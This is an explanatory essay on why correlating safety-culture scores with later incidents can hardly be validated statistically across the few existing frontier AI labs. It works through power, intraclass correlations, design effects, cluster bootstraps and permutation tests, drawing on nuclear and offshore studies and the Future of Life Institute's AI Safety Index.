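# Validating safety culture measures with only a handful of frontier AI labs: the statistical limits

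## Culture measures, predictive validity and the labs available

Safety culture is the set of shared beliefs and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives safety in practice. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced the term after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, concluding that formal procedures need a safety culture to support them. Investigators of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in the United States had reached a similar view, tracing the main deficiencies in reactor safety to management rather than hardware. Researchers have since tried to quantify safety culture in power stations, on oil platforms and in factories.

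Outside groups now grade frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and a few of the grades touch on culture. But a culture score is only worth acting on if it helps, at least somewhat, to predict what will happen at the company later. The usual test is whether organisations with better scores go on to have fewer accidents. That test needs a fair number of both organisations and accidents, and there are only about a dozen frontier AI labs, with hardly any accidents among them.

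### What a culture measure is

Nobody can observe a culture directly. Most studies instead score safety climate, meaning employees' shared perceptions of how their organisation treats safety, usually by questionnaire. A culture measure is any score meant to reflect safety culture, whether it comes from a staff survey, interviews, documents or expert ratings. The outcome is the safety result that the measure is supposed to predict. Predictive validity is how closely scores taken now relate to outcomes recorded later.

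A survey of American nuclear plants illustrates all of these. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, invited about 100 randomly chosen workers at each site in the summer of 2010 and got usable answers from 2,876 people at 63 sites, or 97% of the country's operating plants. Workers rated their agreement with statements such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" on a seven-point scale. Another statement was about being afraid to tell a supervisor about their own mistakes. Each site's score was the average of its workers' answers.

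The researchers then set the scores against plant records. One record was the number of unplanned "scrams", which are immediate reactor shutdowns, usually in response to something unexpected. They compared the 2010 scores with scrams in 2010, which tests concurrent validity, and again with scrams in 2011, which tests predictive validity. (Morrow and colleagues call what they measured safety culture. In the terms above it is climate, since it consists of what employees perceive.)

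Workers may think worse of a plant's management because the plant has just had a bad year, and a same-year comparison cannot separate this from poor culture causing the bad year. Taking the culture score first removes the simplest version of this problem, but not all of it. A plant that did badly in 2010 may keep doing badly in 2011 for reasons unrelated to culture, and its workers' low opinion of management would then appear to predict the 2011 results.

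### Correlation, confidence intervals and power

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from -1 to 1. At 0 there is no straight-line relation between them, and at either extreme one quantity exactly determines the other. When better culture goes with fewer accidents, r is negative. In the nuclear survey, the correlation between a site's overall score in 2010 and its scrams was -0.37 for the same year and -0.27 for 2011. Squaring r gives the share of variation the two quantities have in common, so the 2010 scores shared about 7% of their variation with the 2011 scrams. That link is modest, but a regulator might still want to know about it. A correlation does not show what caused what, and in a small group a single unusual organisation can create or erase one.

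Any correlation from a limited set of organisations is an estimate, and a different year or sample of workers would have given a somewhat different number. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate that shows how far off it could reasonably be. A 95% interval comes from a method whose ranges contain the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions of a study. For a correlation of -0.27 across 63 sites, the interval runs from about -0.49 to -0.02, which is consistent with a strong link or practically none. If a hypothetical study of nine organisations found the same correlation, its interval would run from about -0.79 to 0.48, which is consistent with a very strong protective link or a sizeable link in the opposite direction.

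Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. "Detects" normally means that the result is statistically significant, so data like these would be unlikely if the two quantities were unrelated. Power increases with the size of the effect and the number of observations. Researchers often plan for 80% power, which still means missing one real effect in five. A study with low power will usually find no significant effect whether or not one exists, so a null result is only weak evidence that there is no effect. Morrow and colleagues give the example of a 2003 study of offshore oil and gas installations by Mearns and others. Better safety climate went with fewer accidents, as expected, but the correlations were not statistically significant, which Morrow and colleagues attribute to the sample of only 13 installations.

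### How many labs there are

Thirteen is already more than the number of companies on any of three recent lists from which a researcher might start.

The first is the set of nine companies graded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July 2026: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, looked mainly for companies that had deployed the most capable models, going by a public leaderboard in April 2026, and that continued to invest in new ones. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time of selection, but the institute kept it in for one more edition because of its sustained investment.

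Counting the companies that have published a frontier safety policy gives a different list. Such a policy sets out how a company will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve such companies as of December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

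The shortest list of labs comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pact with President Trump that six companies signed in September 2026. It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. In December, The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* listed SpaceX instead of xAI. Both are Elon Musk's companies, and anyone building a dataset would have to decide which one to count as the lab.

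Together, the three lists contain 16 companies. Only five appear on all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (listed as Google in the accord), Meta and xAI. The overlap leaves out every Chinese company and the only European one in the Index.

A looser definition could include every company that has signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a pledge from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish policies of this kind. Twenty companies have signed, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists several that had done so without publishing a policy, among them Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Signing is a weak criterion because it brings in Samsung, whose framework concerns AI that runs on the user's own device, and IBM, which has only summarised its existing governance practices. Even among the twelve, METR notes that Cohere's and Nvidia's policies emphasise risks in particular domains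 and do not focus solely on catastrophe. If the outcome of interest is a catastrophic accident or misuse, including a company that could hardly cause one adds very little information. Few companies build models at the frontier, so any definition strict enough to make the labs comparable leaves about a dozen or fewer.

A study can only use labs for which it has a score, and no single public scoring covers all 16, so the number of usable labs is smaller still.

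### The nearest thing to a dataset

The Future of Life Institute's Index is the closest thing the public has to a measure taken across labs on one scale. For the fourth edition (July 2026), the institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, benchmark results, press reports and a questionnaire to the companies. They sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). Seven outside experts each gave letter grades in the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give the indicators within each domain. Using the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0, the institute averaged these grades into a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores into an overall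 score.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Governance and accountability | Also on METR's list and in the accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
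| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The scores vary enough to be useful, with three companies above 2 and five below 1. The smaller gaps, such as the hundredth of a point between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, are harder to interpret. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed, or whether the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind is larger than that disagreement.

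The Index grades practices and disclosures rather than culture, and the institute warns that its focus on documentable practices "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". Two of the 37 indicators address culture directly. "Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record" covers whether employees feel safe raising safety concerns, judged from leaders' behaviour, third-party evidence and past incidents. "Risk Governance" includes a safety-oriented culture alongside other things, such as clear ownership of risks. The reviewers graded whole domains, so the published grades combine these two indicators with others, such as company structure and whistleblowing policies, and no one can extract a separate culture score from them.

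Some of the other indicators are only distantly related to culture. In the information-sharing domain, a company earns credit for answering the institute's own questionnaire and for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. For Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, the institute says the rating largely reflects China's regulatory environment rather than company leadership. One indicator covers past safety incidents, which is a problem if incidents are also the outcome the measure is meant to predict.

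Meta shows how far a company's culture can differ from its documents. Its written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the institute told the company to "align culture with policy" because Meta was actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. A measure based only on documents would have counted the policy in Meta's favor without detecting the enforcement.

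*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the other public scoring across labs. It scored the published policies of METR's twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The criteria are more finely specified than the Index's, and anyone can check the reasoning behind each score. The main worry is that the scores describe what companies have committed to in writing, which the paper warns may not reflect practice. Only five companies have both a framework score and an Index score, so checking one against the other is again limited by the small sample.

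### What staff themselves report

The obvious remedy would be to ask a random sample of staff at each lab the same questions and publish the averages by lab, as the nuclear researchers did for the plants. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published such a survey, though labs may well run their own internally.

The nearest substitute is much weaker. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity. These are good climate questions, but the figures pool workers across employers, so they cannot be used to rank labs, and the question about keeping quiet combines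 safety with accuracy and capability.

Staff views also reach the public through journalists. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. Such reporting can turn up things no questionnaire would ask about, but it covers only people willing to talk to a reporter and can't be turned into a score comparable across nine companies.

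### Few labs and few severe events

The first limit is therefore the small number of labs, and better surveys would not fix it. Even an excellent questionnaire given to every employee at nine companies would yield only nine company averages.

The second shortage is of severe events, meaning accidents or misuse with catastrophic or near-catastrophic harm. Real nuclear accidents are also extremely rare, so Morrow and colleagues used scrams and inspection findings, which happen often enough to differ from plant to plant. Waiting for severe events would be even worse in AI, where, as Stelling and colleagues argue, some harms could be irreversible or global and leave no chance to learn by trial and error. The Index does describe wrongful-death lawsuits over chatbots and a reported link between Anthropic's model and a military strike that killed around 120 children. But whether the strike should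 count against Anthropic is disputed, and nothing on the scale of Chernobyl has happened at any lab.

Each shortage makes the other worse. Suppose the nine Index scores were a culture measure and exactly one of the nine companies had a severe event in the following year. If the lowest-scoring company had the event, the correlation between scores and events would be -0.42, stronger than any the nuclear survey found between its overall score and scrams. If the highest-scoring company had it, the correlation would be +0.61.

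## Deciding what counts as one observation

The unit of analysis is whatever a study counts as one observation, which could be an employee, a team, a lab or a lab in a given year. A study comparing nine labs can get more observations by choosing a smaller unit. Suppose someone surveys 1,000 people at each lab, enters the lab's average culture score and accident record in each employee's row, and finds a correlation of -0.27. Statistical software that treats the rows as 9,000 separate observations would report a 95% confidence interval from about -0.29 to -0.25, instead of the -0.79 to 0.48 it would report for nine labs.

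The wide interval is the right one because the rows for all 1,000 employees repeat the same accident record. The thousandth answer makes the lab's culture score slightly more precise but adds no information about its accidents.

Researchers in other industries generally accept this loss. In *Leading and lagging*, Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010) invited about 16,000 employees of a multinational manufacturer to take a safety climate survey, and 8,198 people at 82 sites responded. The researchers could match enough answers to incident records at only 62 sites, so they reduced the answers of 7,728 employees to 62 site averages, a number they describe as "relatively small". *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011) had 2,188 respondents but only 28 offshore installations on which to count leaks.

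### How much of an answer belongs to the organisation

Averaging answers within an organisation makes sense only if the people there see the organisation in somewhat the same way. Two intraclass correlations measure this. ICC(1) is the share of the variation in individual answers that lies between organisations rather than between colleagues. ICC(2) is the reliability of the organisations' averages, or roughly how well they would agree with averages from a second sample of the same size from each organisation.

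Both come from an analysis of variance, which compares how far the site averages spread (the between-site mean square, MSB) with how far colleagues spread around their own site's average (the within-site mean square, MSW). The ratio MSB/MSW is called F. Even if all sites were identical, their averages would differ a bit through the luck of who answered, and F would come out near 1. Anything above 1 suggests real differences between sites. With k respondents per site:

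ICC(1) = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) × MSW) = (F − 1) / (F + k − 1)

ICC(2) = (MSB − MSW) / MSB = (F − 1) / F

For the American nuclear survey, Morrow and colleagues give F = 3.71 for the overall culture score, with an average of 46 respondents at each of 63 sites. They don't give a figure for ICC(1), but it follows from those numbers:

ICC(1) = 2.71 / 48.71 = 0.056

ICC(2) = 2.71 / 3.71 = 0.73

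Under 6% of the variation in answers lay between plants, and the rest lay between people working at the same plant. The plant averages were still fairly reliable, because averaging 46 people's answers cancels out much of the individual variation. Their reliability was 0.73, above the usual cut-off of 0.70.

The survey's nine sub-scores differed a lot in this respect. The table shows four cases, calculated from the published F values, and the number of respondents per site needed to reach a reliability of 0.90.

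| Score | F | ICC(1) | ICC(2) with 46 respondents | Respondents needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3.71 | 0.056 | 0.73 | about 150 |
| Management commitment to safety | 5.09 | 0.082 | 0.80 | about 100 |
| Willingness to raise concerns | 2.06 | 0.023 | 0.51 | about 390 |
| Personal responsibility for safety | 1.42 | 0.009 | 0.30 | about 990 |

People worried about AI labs would probably most like to have the sub-score for willingness to raise concerns, but it is one of the harder ones to measure at the level of an organisation. A few hundred people per lab would be enough to measure it, but forty-six would not.

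The effect of a larger survey follows from a version of the formula that starts from ICC(1):

ICC(2) = k × ICC(1) / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC(1))

With 1,000 respondents per lab and the nuclear survey's ICC(1) of 0.056, the reliability of a lab's average rises to 0.98, but this improves validation only slightly. Noise in the culture score shrinks a correlation by the square root of the score's reliability, so a true correlation of -0.30 would show up on average as about -0.26 with 46 respondents per lab and as nearly -0.30 with 1,000. The interval across nine labs would be about equally wide in both cases.

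The nuclear figure may not carry over to AI. American plants share a regulator and an industry body, while the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's Index are spread over three continents, so the labs may well differ more than the plants did. If so, even fewer respondents per lab would be enough. But some of the extra difference would come from how people in different countries use a seven-point scale, and ICC(1) does not separate this from differences in safety culture.

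Nine labs are also too few to estimate ICC(1) precisely. If a survey of nine labs with 46 respondents each produced the same F of 3.71, the 95% interval for ICC(1) would run from roughly 1% to 22%, against about 4% to 9% for the 63 plants. The estimate also depends somewhat on the formula. Shieh (2012) compared the standard formula with an alternative and found that they differ in bias and in typical error. Anyone doing these calculations can use the free R package *multilevel*, by Bliese and others, which also simulates power for grouped data.

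### Surveying the same labs every year

If more people don't help, more years might. Nine labs surveyed annually for five years give 45 lab-years. The trouble is that a lab with a good score this year will probably have a good score next year, and a lab with many incidents will probably go on having many. The design effect measures how much this repetition costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρx × ρe

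Here m is the number of yearly observations per lab, ρx is the correlation between a lab's culture scores in different years, and ρe is the same correlation for the part of the outcome that culture does not explain. Dividing the number of lab-years by the design effect gives the number of independent observations that would be equally informative.

Suppose both correlations are 0.8. The design effect is then 1 + 4 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 3.56, so the 45 observations from surveying nine labs for five years are equivalent to 45 / 3.56 ≈ 13 independent observations. The four years after the first add about as much information as surveying four more labs once.

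Further years add even less. The next table gives the number of independent observations from nine labs for different hypothetical correlations, with ρx = ρe in every row.

| ρx and ρe | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | Limit, however many years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.4 | 22.5 | 27.7 | 36.0 |
| 0.8 | 11.0 | 12.6 | 13.3 | 14.1 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 10.0 |

The 9,000-row survey is the extreme case because every row for a lab is identical. Both correlations are therefore 1, the design effect equals the number of rows per lab, and the formula gives an effective sample size of nine.

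The formula assumes that any two years at the same lab are equally alike. If years further apart are less alike, a long series gives somewhat more information than the table suggests. But the companies would have to remain identifiable for that long, and it is already unclear whether to count xAI or SpaceX as the lab.

Offshore oil gives some idea of how stable staff surveys are. *Safety climate as an indicator for major accident risk* (Kvalheim, Antonsen and Haugen, 2016) examined climate scores from Norwegian installations before three major close calls. The scores changed so little that the researchers doubted whether the trends would have prompted managers to act, which fits a high ρx. *Safety climate, safety management practice and safety performance in offshore environments* (Mearns, Whitaker and Flin, 2003) covered 13 installations in each of two years, nine of them both times. If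 both correlations were 0.8, these 26 installation-years would be worth about 19 independent observations, only two more than the 17 different installations surveyed. Aalberg, Kvalheim and colleagues had a large dataset of 49,500 respondents, but it took eight survey rounds between 2001 and 2015 to collect.

The Index looks less stable. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta rose from 6th place to 4th between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, while xAI fell from 4th to 7th. Under the formula, a score that moves more has a lower ρx, so repeated editions should contain more information. That helps only if the scores moved because safety culture changed. The institute lists a more detailed safety framework among Meta's recent progress, but a company can publish one without any change in how its staff treat safety. Random movement in a score also lowers ρx, so it makes 45 lab-years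 look more informative while weakening the correlation they are used to estimate.

These moves also mean that a study's result can depend on which edition of the ranking it uses. A researcher might have taken the December 2025 ranking, which put xAI fourth, as the culture measure and planned to count incidents until the end of 2026. The evidence for the July edition closed on 3 June, with almost seven months of counting left, and that edition put xAI seventh. A serious incident at xAI in the autumn would then count against the measure under the December ranking and in its favour under the July one, so a researcher who chose the ranking afterwards could get either answer.

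The plan therefore has to specify in advance which score is paired with which incidents. The simplest rule is to use the last score whose evidence period ended before incident counting began, and to stop counting when the evidence period for the next score ends. This leaves a window of only about six months, in which few labs will have had an incident of any size.

### Testing significance with nine clusters

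The design effect depends on two correlations that nobody knows for AI labs. Cluster-robust standard errors can be calculated without guessing them. A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth, and a significance test divides the estimate by it to get a t-statistic. The cluster-robust method treats each lab as a cluster, adds up the regression's errors within each lab, weighted by the culture score, and measures how much these totals vary between labs. Because it uses only the totals, it requires no assumption about how alike a lab's years are.

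With nine labs, though, there are only nine totals, and the method assumes many. The totals also tend to be too small. The regression line is fitted to these same nine labs and is pulled most towards any lab with an extreme score, so the leftover errors tend to be smaller than the real ones. This makes the standard error too small and the t-statistic too large, so the test too often finds effects that aren't there.

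Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, warned that this can happen with anywhere from 5 to 30 clusters. In the simulations that Cameron and colleagues ran, standard methods could find an effect where none existed 10% of the time, twice the 5% that the tests promised. Their remedy, which brought the rate back to 5%, is known as the wild cluster bootstrap. Applied to the 45 lab-years, it goes like this:

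1. Fit the regression with the culture score left out, as if culture had no effect, and keep each lab-year's predicted outcome and its error.
2. Toss a coin for each lab. On tails, reverse the sign of all five of that lab's errors. Add the errors back to the predictions to get an artificial dataset in which culture has no effect.
3. Run the full regression, with the culture score included, on the artificial data and record the t-statistic.
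4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of artificial t-statistics at least as large, ignoring sign, as the one from the real data.

Flipping one coin per lab keeps each lab's five years together, so the artificial data have the same correlation between years as the real data. The test then compares the real t-statistic with those that chance produces for these nine labs, rather than with a standard distribution meant for large samples.

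Nine coins can fall in 512 ways. Reversing all nine gives a t-statistic of the same size, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/512, or 0.004, which is fine. A study restricted to the five labs that are on all three lists of frontier developers would have 32 patterns and a smallest p-value of 0.06. It could never reach significance at the 5% level, however strong the effect. (Using multipliers with more than two possible values gets round this.)

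The method can fail badly when only one or two labs satisfy a yes-or-no culture measure, such as having a particular whistleblowing policy. The version above then almost never finds an effect, while a version that skips the no-effect assumption in step 1 finds effects far too often.

The wild bootstrap had performed well in simulations with as few as five clusters, but the theory behind it assumed a large number. *The wild bootstrap with a small number of large clusters* gives conditions under which a variant of the test is valid with few clusters, provided that each contains many observations. Five annual scores per lab hardly meet that requirement.

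An alternative is the jackknife, which drops one lab at a time, refits the regression, and builds the standard error from how much the estimate moves. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap* (2023) cites theoretical results that make it generally more reliable and more conservative than the usual cluster-robust formula. With nine labs, the jackknife is worth running in any case, because the nine refits show whether a single company is responsible for the whole result.

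All of this only corrects the false-alarm rate. The bootstrap doesn't add labs to the sample, and a valid test on nine labs will usually find nothing significant.

### Comparing teams within labs

Teams are a more promising unit than years. Thirty teams in each of nine labs give 270 units, and detecting a correlation of 0.3 with 80% power takes only about 85 independent ones. Subtracting each lab's average, so that teams are compared only with others in the same lab, still leaves 261 independent pieces of information.

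Team averages are noisier than lab averages because they rest on fewer people. Suppose each team has ten respondents and 10% of the variation in answers lies between teams. The reliability of a team's average is then 0.53, and a true correlation of 0.30 would show up as about 0.22. A study of 270 teams would still detect a correlation of that size more than 90% of the time.

Payne and colleagues point out another advantage of comparisons within one company. Their 62 sites shared top management's safety goals and a single definition of an incident, whereas nine labs would each have their own definition.

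The practical difficulty is recording outcomes team by team. This is natural on a factory floor, where it is clear which group had an injury. Morrow and colleagues describe a 2000 study by Zohar that counted minor injuries needing medical attention over five months in work groups at a single manufacturing company. When an AI model does something harmful after release, the people who trained it, tested it and built the product around it may all have contributed, so assigning the incident to one team could be close to arbitrary. Outcomes that start with a single team, such as an unauthorised change to a training run, suit this design much better.

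A more basic problem is that a relation between teams need not hold between labs. Here is a made-up example with three labs, each with three teams, and culture scores on a seven-point scale:

| Lab | Scores of its three teams | Incidents at those teams | Lab's average score | Lab's average incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4, 5 | 5, 4, 3 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 8, 7, 6 | 5 | 7 |
| C | 5, 6, 7 | 11, 10, 9 | 6 | 10 |

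Within each lab, each extra point of culture goes with one fewer incident, a correlation of -1. Between labs, each extra point goes with three more incidents, a correlation of +1. Pooling all nine teams gives a correlation of +0.45, which describes neither relation. This pattern could arise simply because lab C runs many more AI agents than lab A or logs its incidents more carefully.

(Statisticians call it the ecological fallacy when someone assumes that a relation between groups also holds inside them. The danger with team data is the same mistake in reverse.)

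Rather than choosing between the two relations, a study can estimate both at once:

outcome = a + bW × (team's score − lab's average) + bB × lab's average + lab effect + team error

The coefficient bW describes how teams differ within a lab, and 270 teams are enough to estimate it well. A lab can use it to decide which of its own teams to worry about. A regulator or insurer comparing labs needs bB, which describes how labs differ from one another. The estimate of bB still depends on nine lab averages, and it is about as uncertain as it would be if nobody had collected team data.

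Some of the most important features of a lab's culture may not vary between its teams. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. It also finds that Google DeepMind is unclear about which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Every team at OpenAI works under the same override, so comparing those teams cannot show whether the override makes accidents more likely. In the nuclear survey, too, management commitment was the sub-score that differed most between sites.

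### Which unit the 1990 Norwegian survey used

One older survey looks like a close precedent for the AI problem. *Associations between safety and contingency measures and occupational accidents* (1994) reports on a spring 1990 survey of workers on the Norwegian continental shelf, with 915 answers from eight platforms and five companies. The response rate was 92%, far above the roughly 50% in the nuclear and manufacturing surveys. The study found "substantial correlations" between accident frequency and factors including commitment to safety work, social support and workers' satisfaction with safety measures.

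It is unclear from the abstract whether those correlations are across 915 workers or eight platforms. The stated aim concerns accidents among employees, which suggests workers, but the conclusion is about injury rates, which normally describe groups. This matters because a correlation of 0.07 would be statistically significant across 915 workers, but it would have to exceed 0.70 across eight platforms.

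If the unit was the worker, the result may mean only that people who had been hurt had a lower opinion of safety on their platform. That would be unsurprising, since Payne and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Brown and Holmes in which employees who had had an accident rated management's concern for safety lower than those who had not. This pattern could hold on every platform even if the platforms' average ratings were unrelated to their accident rates. Citing the survey as evidence about organisations therefore requires first checking the full paper to see which unit it used.

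*Risk perception and safety in Norwegian offshore workers* describes a 1994 follow-up to the survey with 1,138 respondents, significantly fewer of whom felt at risk than in 1990. If the follow-up covered the same eight platforms and both correlations were again 0.8, the two waves' answers, just over 2,000 in total, would be equivalent to about ten independent observations.

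## Calculating what a comparison across labs can detect

The number of labs mostly determines what a comparison between them can detect, because adding employees, years or teams helps little. The calculations below assume the best case, in which every lab has an accurate culture score from the same survey and an outcome on a continuous scale, such as incidents per million hours of agent work, with incidents counted the same way at every lab. No real study would meet all these conditions, and a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a lab had a severe event, would provide even less information.

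### The smallest correlation that reaches significance

The usual test converts a correlation r across n labs into a t-statistic:

t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

If culture and incidents were unrelated, chance would push t beyond a known cut-off, t*, only 5% of the time, counting both directions. The cut-off depends on n − 2, the degrees of freedom. Solving the formula for r gives the smallest correlation, positive or negative, that reaches p < 0.05:

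r* = t* / √(t*² + n − 2)

For nine labs, t* is 2.365, so r* = 2.365 / √(5.59 + 7) = 0.67. The last column of the table shows the power of each comparison if the true correlation is -0.30.

| Organisations | An example | Smallest significant correlation | Power if the true r is -0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Signatories of the White House accord | 0.81 | 9% |
| 8 | The Index companies with one missing | 0.71 | 11% |
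| 9 | All the Index companies | 0.67 | 12% |
| 12 | Companies on METR's list | 0.58 | 16% |
| 13 | Installations in the North Sea study | 0.55 | 17% |
| 16 | Every company on any of the three lists | 0.50 | 21% |
| 63 | Sites in the American nuclear survey | 0.25 | 68% |

These thresholds are very high by the standards of other industries. Morrow and colleagues published 220 correlations from the nuclear survey, comparing ten culture scores with eleven performance measures in each of two years. The strongest was -0.48, between how readily staff questioned unsafe conditions and the number of safety complaints the regulator received from the site in the following year. None of the 220 correlations would have been significant if the same values had come from nine plants, or even sixteen.

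### Nine labs and a true correlation of -0.3

A true correlation of -0.3 is a slightly generous guess. Morrow and colleagues expected a correlation between 0.20 and 0.30 in size, and *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) reports an average correlation of -0.24 between a group's climate and its later injuries.

Calculating an interval or the power takes one more tool. Estimates of r scatter unevenly around the truth because they can't go past -1 or 1. The Fisher z-transformation stretches the scale so that the scatter is close to a normal curve:

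z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1 / √(n − 3)

Suppose a study of nine labs observes a correlation of -0.30. Its Fisher z is -0.31, and the standard error is 1/√6, or 0.41. The 95% interval is -0.31 ± 1.96 × 0.41, which runs from -1.11 to 0.49. Converting back to correlations gives an interval from -0.80 to 0.45.

The power calculation starts from an assumed true correlation. If that correlation is -0.30, the estimates of z scatter around -0.31. To be significant in that direction, an estimated correlation has to reach -0.67, where z is -0.80, which is 1.2 standard errors further from zero. About 11% of a normal curve lies beyond that point, and there is a further 0.3% chance of a significant result in the wrong direction, so total power is about 12%.

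The number of organisations needed for 80% power comes from the same quantities:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)² + 3

Detecting a true correlation of -0.30 with 80% power takes about 85 organisations. At -0.24, the average that Beus and colleagues found, it takes 134, and at -0.20 it takes 194. Even the loosest list of AI developers, the Seoul signatories, has only 20. A comparison of nine labs has 80% power only if the true correlation is about -0.8 or stronger, and the culture score would then share nearly two-thirds of its variation with incidents. There is no obvious reason why a staff survey would track incidents that closely at AI labs when it has not come close anywhere else.

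### The significance filter

Low power also makes significant results misleading, an effect statisticians call the significance filter. With nine labs, a correlation must be at least 0.67 in size to be significant, so any significant estimate is more than twice the size of the true value of 0.30. If many teams ran this study, the significant correlations would average about 0.75 in size, and roughly one in forty would have the wrong sign.

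The exaggeration is larger when measured as shared variation. If the true correlation is -0.30, culture scores and incidents share 9% of their variation, but the weakest result that could pass the test would imply 44%. An insurer who priced policies on the published figure would give far too large a discount for good culture scores.

The significance filter can also make a sound replication look like a refutation. A second team that repeated the study on the next year's data would have an 88% chance of finding nothing significant, even if nothing about the labs had changed. With 63 organisations the problem is much smaller, because the significance threshold falls to 0.25, below the true value, and the significant estimates would average about 0.36.

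The data from a single study can't show whether the filter has operated. Researchers can guard against it by calculating the threshold before they collect data, then publishing the estimate and its interval whether the estimate falls above or below the threshold.

### What ranks and permutations can rescue

The t-test assumes roughly normal data, which nobody can check with nine labs. A permutation test doesn't need that assumption. It keeps the culture scores fixed, shuffles the outcomes among the labs, and recalculates the correlation for every possible arrangement or for a large random sample of them. The p-value is the share of these arrangements that give a correlation at least as strong as the real one. The test assumes only that every arrangement would have been equally likely if culture made no difference.

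A rank test does the same after replacing each value with its position in the order, so it does not matter how much worse the worst lab is than the others. Spearman's correlation is the ordinary correlation calculated on these positions.

With very few labs, even the lowest p-value that either method can give is high. Four labs can fall in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. If incidents line up with culture perfectly, only that order and its exact reverse are as extreme, so p = 2/24 = 0.083, and four labs can never reach significance. Five labs have 120 orders, and a perfect one gives p = 2/120 = 0.017, but the result is no longer significant if two neighbouring labs swap places. *The relationship between a worksite's perceived safety climate and its safety performance* (James, 2023) surveyed three offshore worksites in the United Kingdom, and a comparison across three sites can't give a p-value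 below 0.33.

A comparison of two groups of labs also has a smallest possible two-sided p-value. If three labs have a whistleblowing policy and three don't, there are 20 ways to choose which three have it, so p would be 2/20 = 0.10 even if every lab without the policy had more incidents than every lab with it. With nine labs split four against five, p can get as low as 0.016. If only two of the nine lack the policy, the minimum is 2/36, or 0.056, so a study of the nine Index companies could not find a significant difference at the 0.05 level for a practice that all but two of them share.

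These tests make the p-value trustworthy but add little or no power. With nine labs, Spearman's correlation has to reach 0.70 to be significant, compared with 0.67 for Pearson's.

### When one lab makes the result

They are most useful when the data are uneven. The hypothetical dataset below gives culture scores on a seven-point scale and incident rates for nine labs. For each lab, the last column shows the correlation across the other eight.

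| Lab | Culture score | Incident rate | Correlation without this lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | -0.84 |
| B | 4 | 4 | -0.77 |
| C | 5 | 3 | -0.75 |
| D | 5 | 1 | -0.77 |
| E | 5 | 5 | -0.78 |
| F | 5 | 3 | -0.75 |
| G | 6 | 2 | -0.74 |
| H | 6 | 4 | -0.83 |
| I | 2 | 12 | 0.00 |

Across all nine labs the correlation is -0.76, and the t-test gives p = 0.02. This apparent validation depends on lab I. Dropping that lab takes the correlation to exactly zero, while dropping any other lab hardly changes it. The permutation test gives a higher p-value, 0.065, because one shuffle in nine puts the rate of 12 beside the lowest culture score, and a little over half of those shuffles produce a correlation at least as strong as the real one. Spearman's correlation is only -0.32, which is far from significant.

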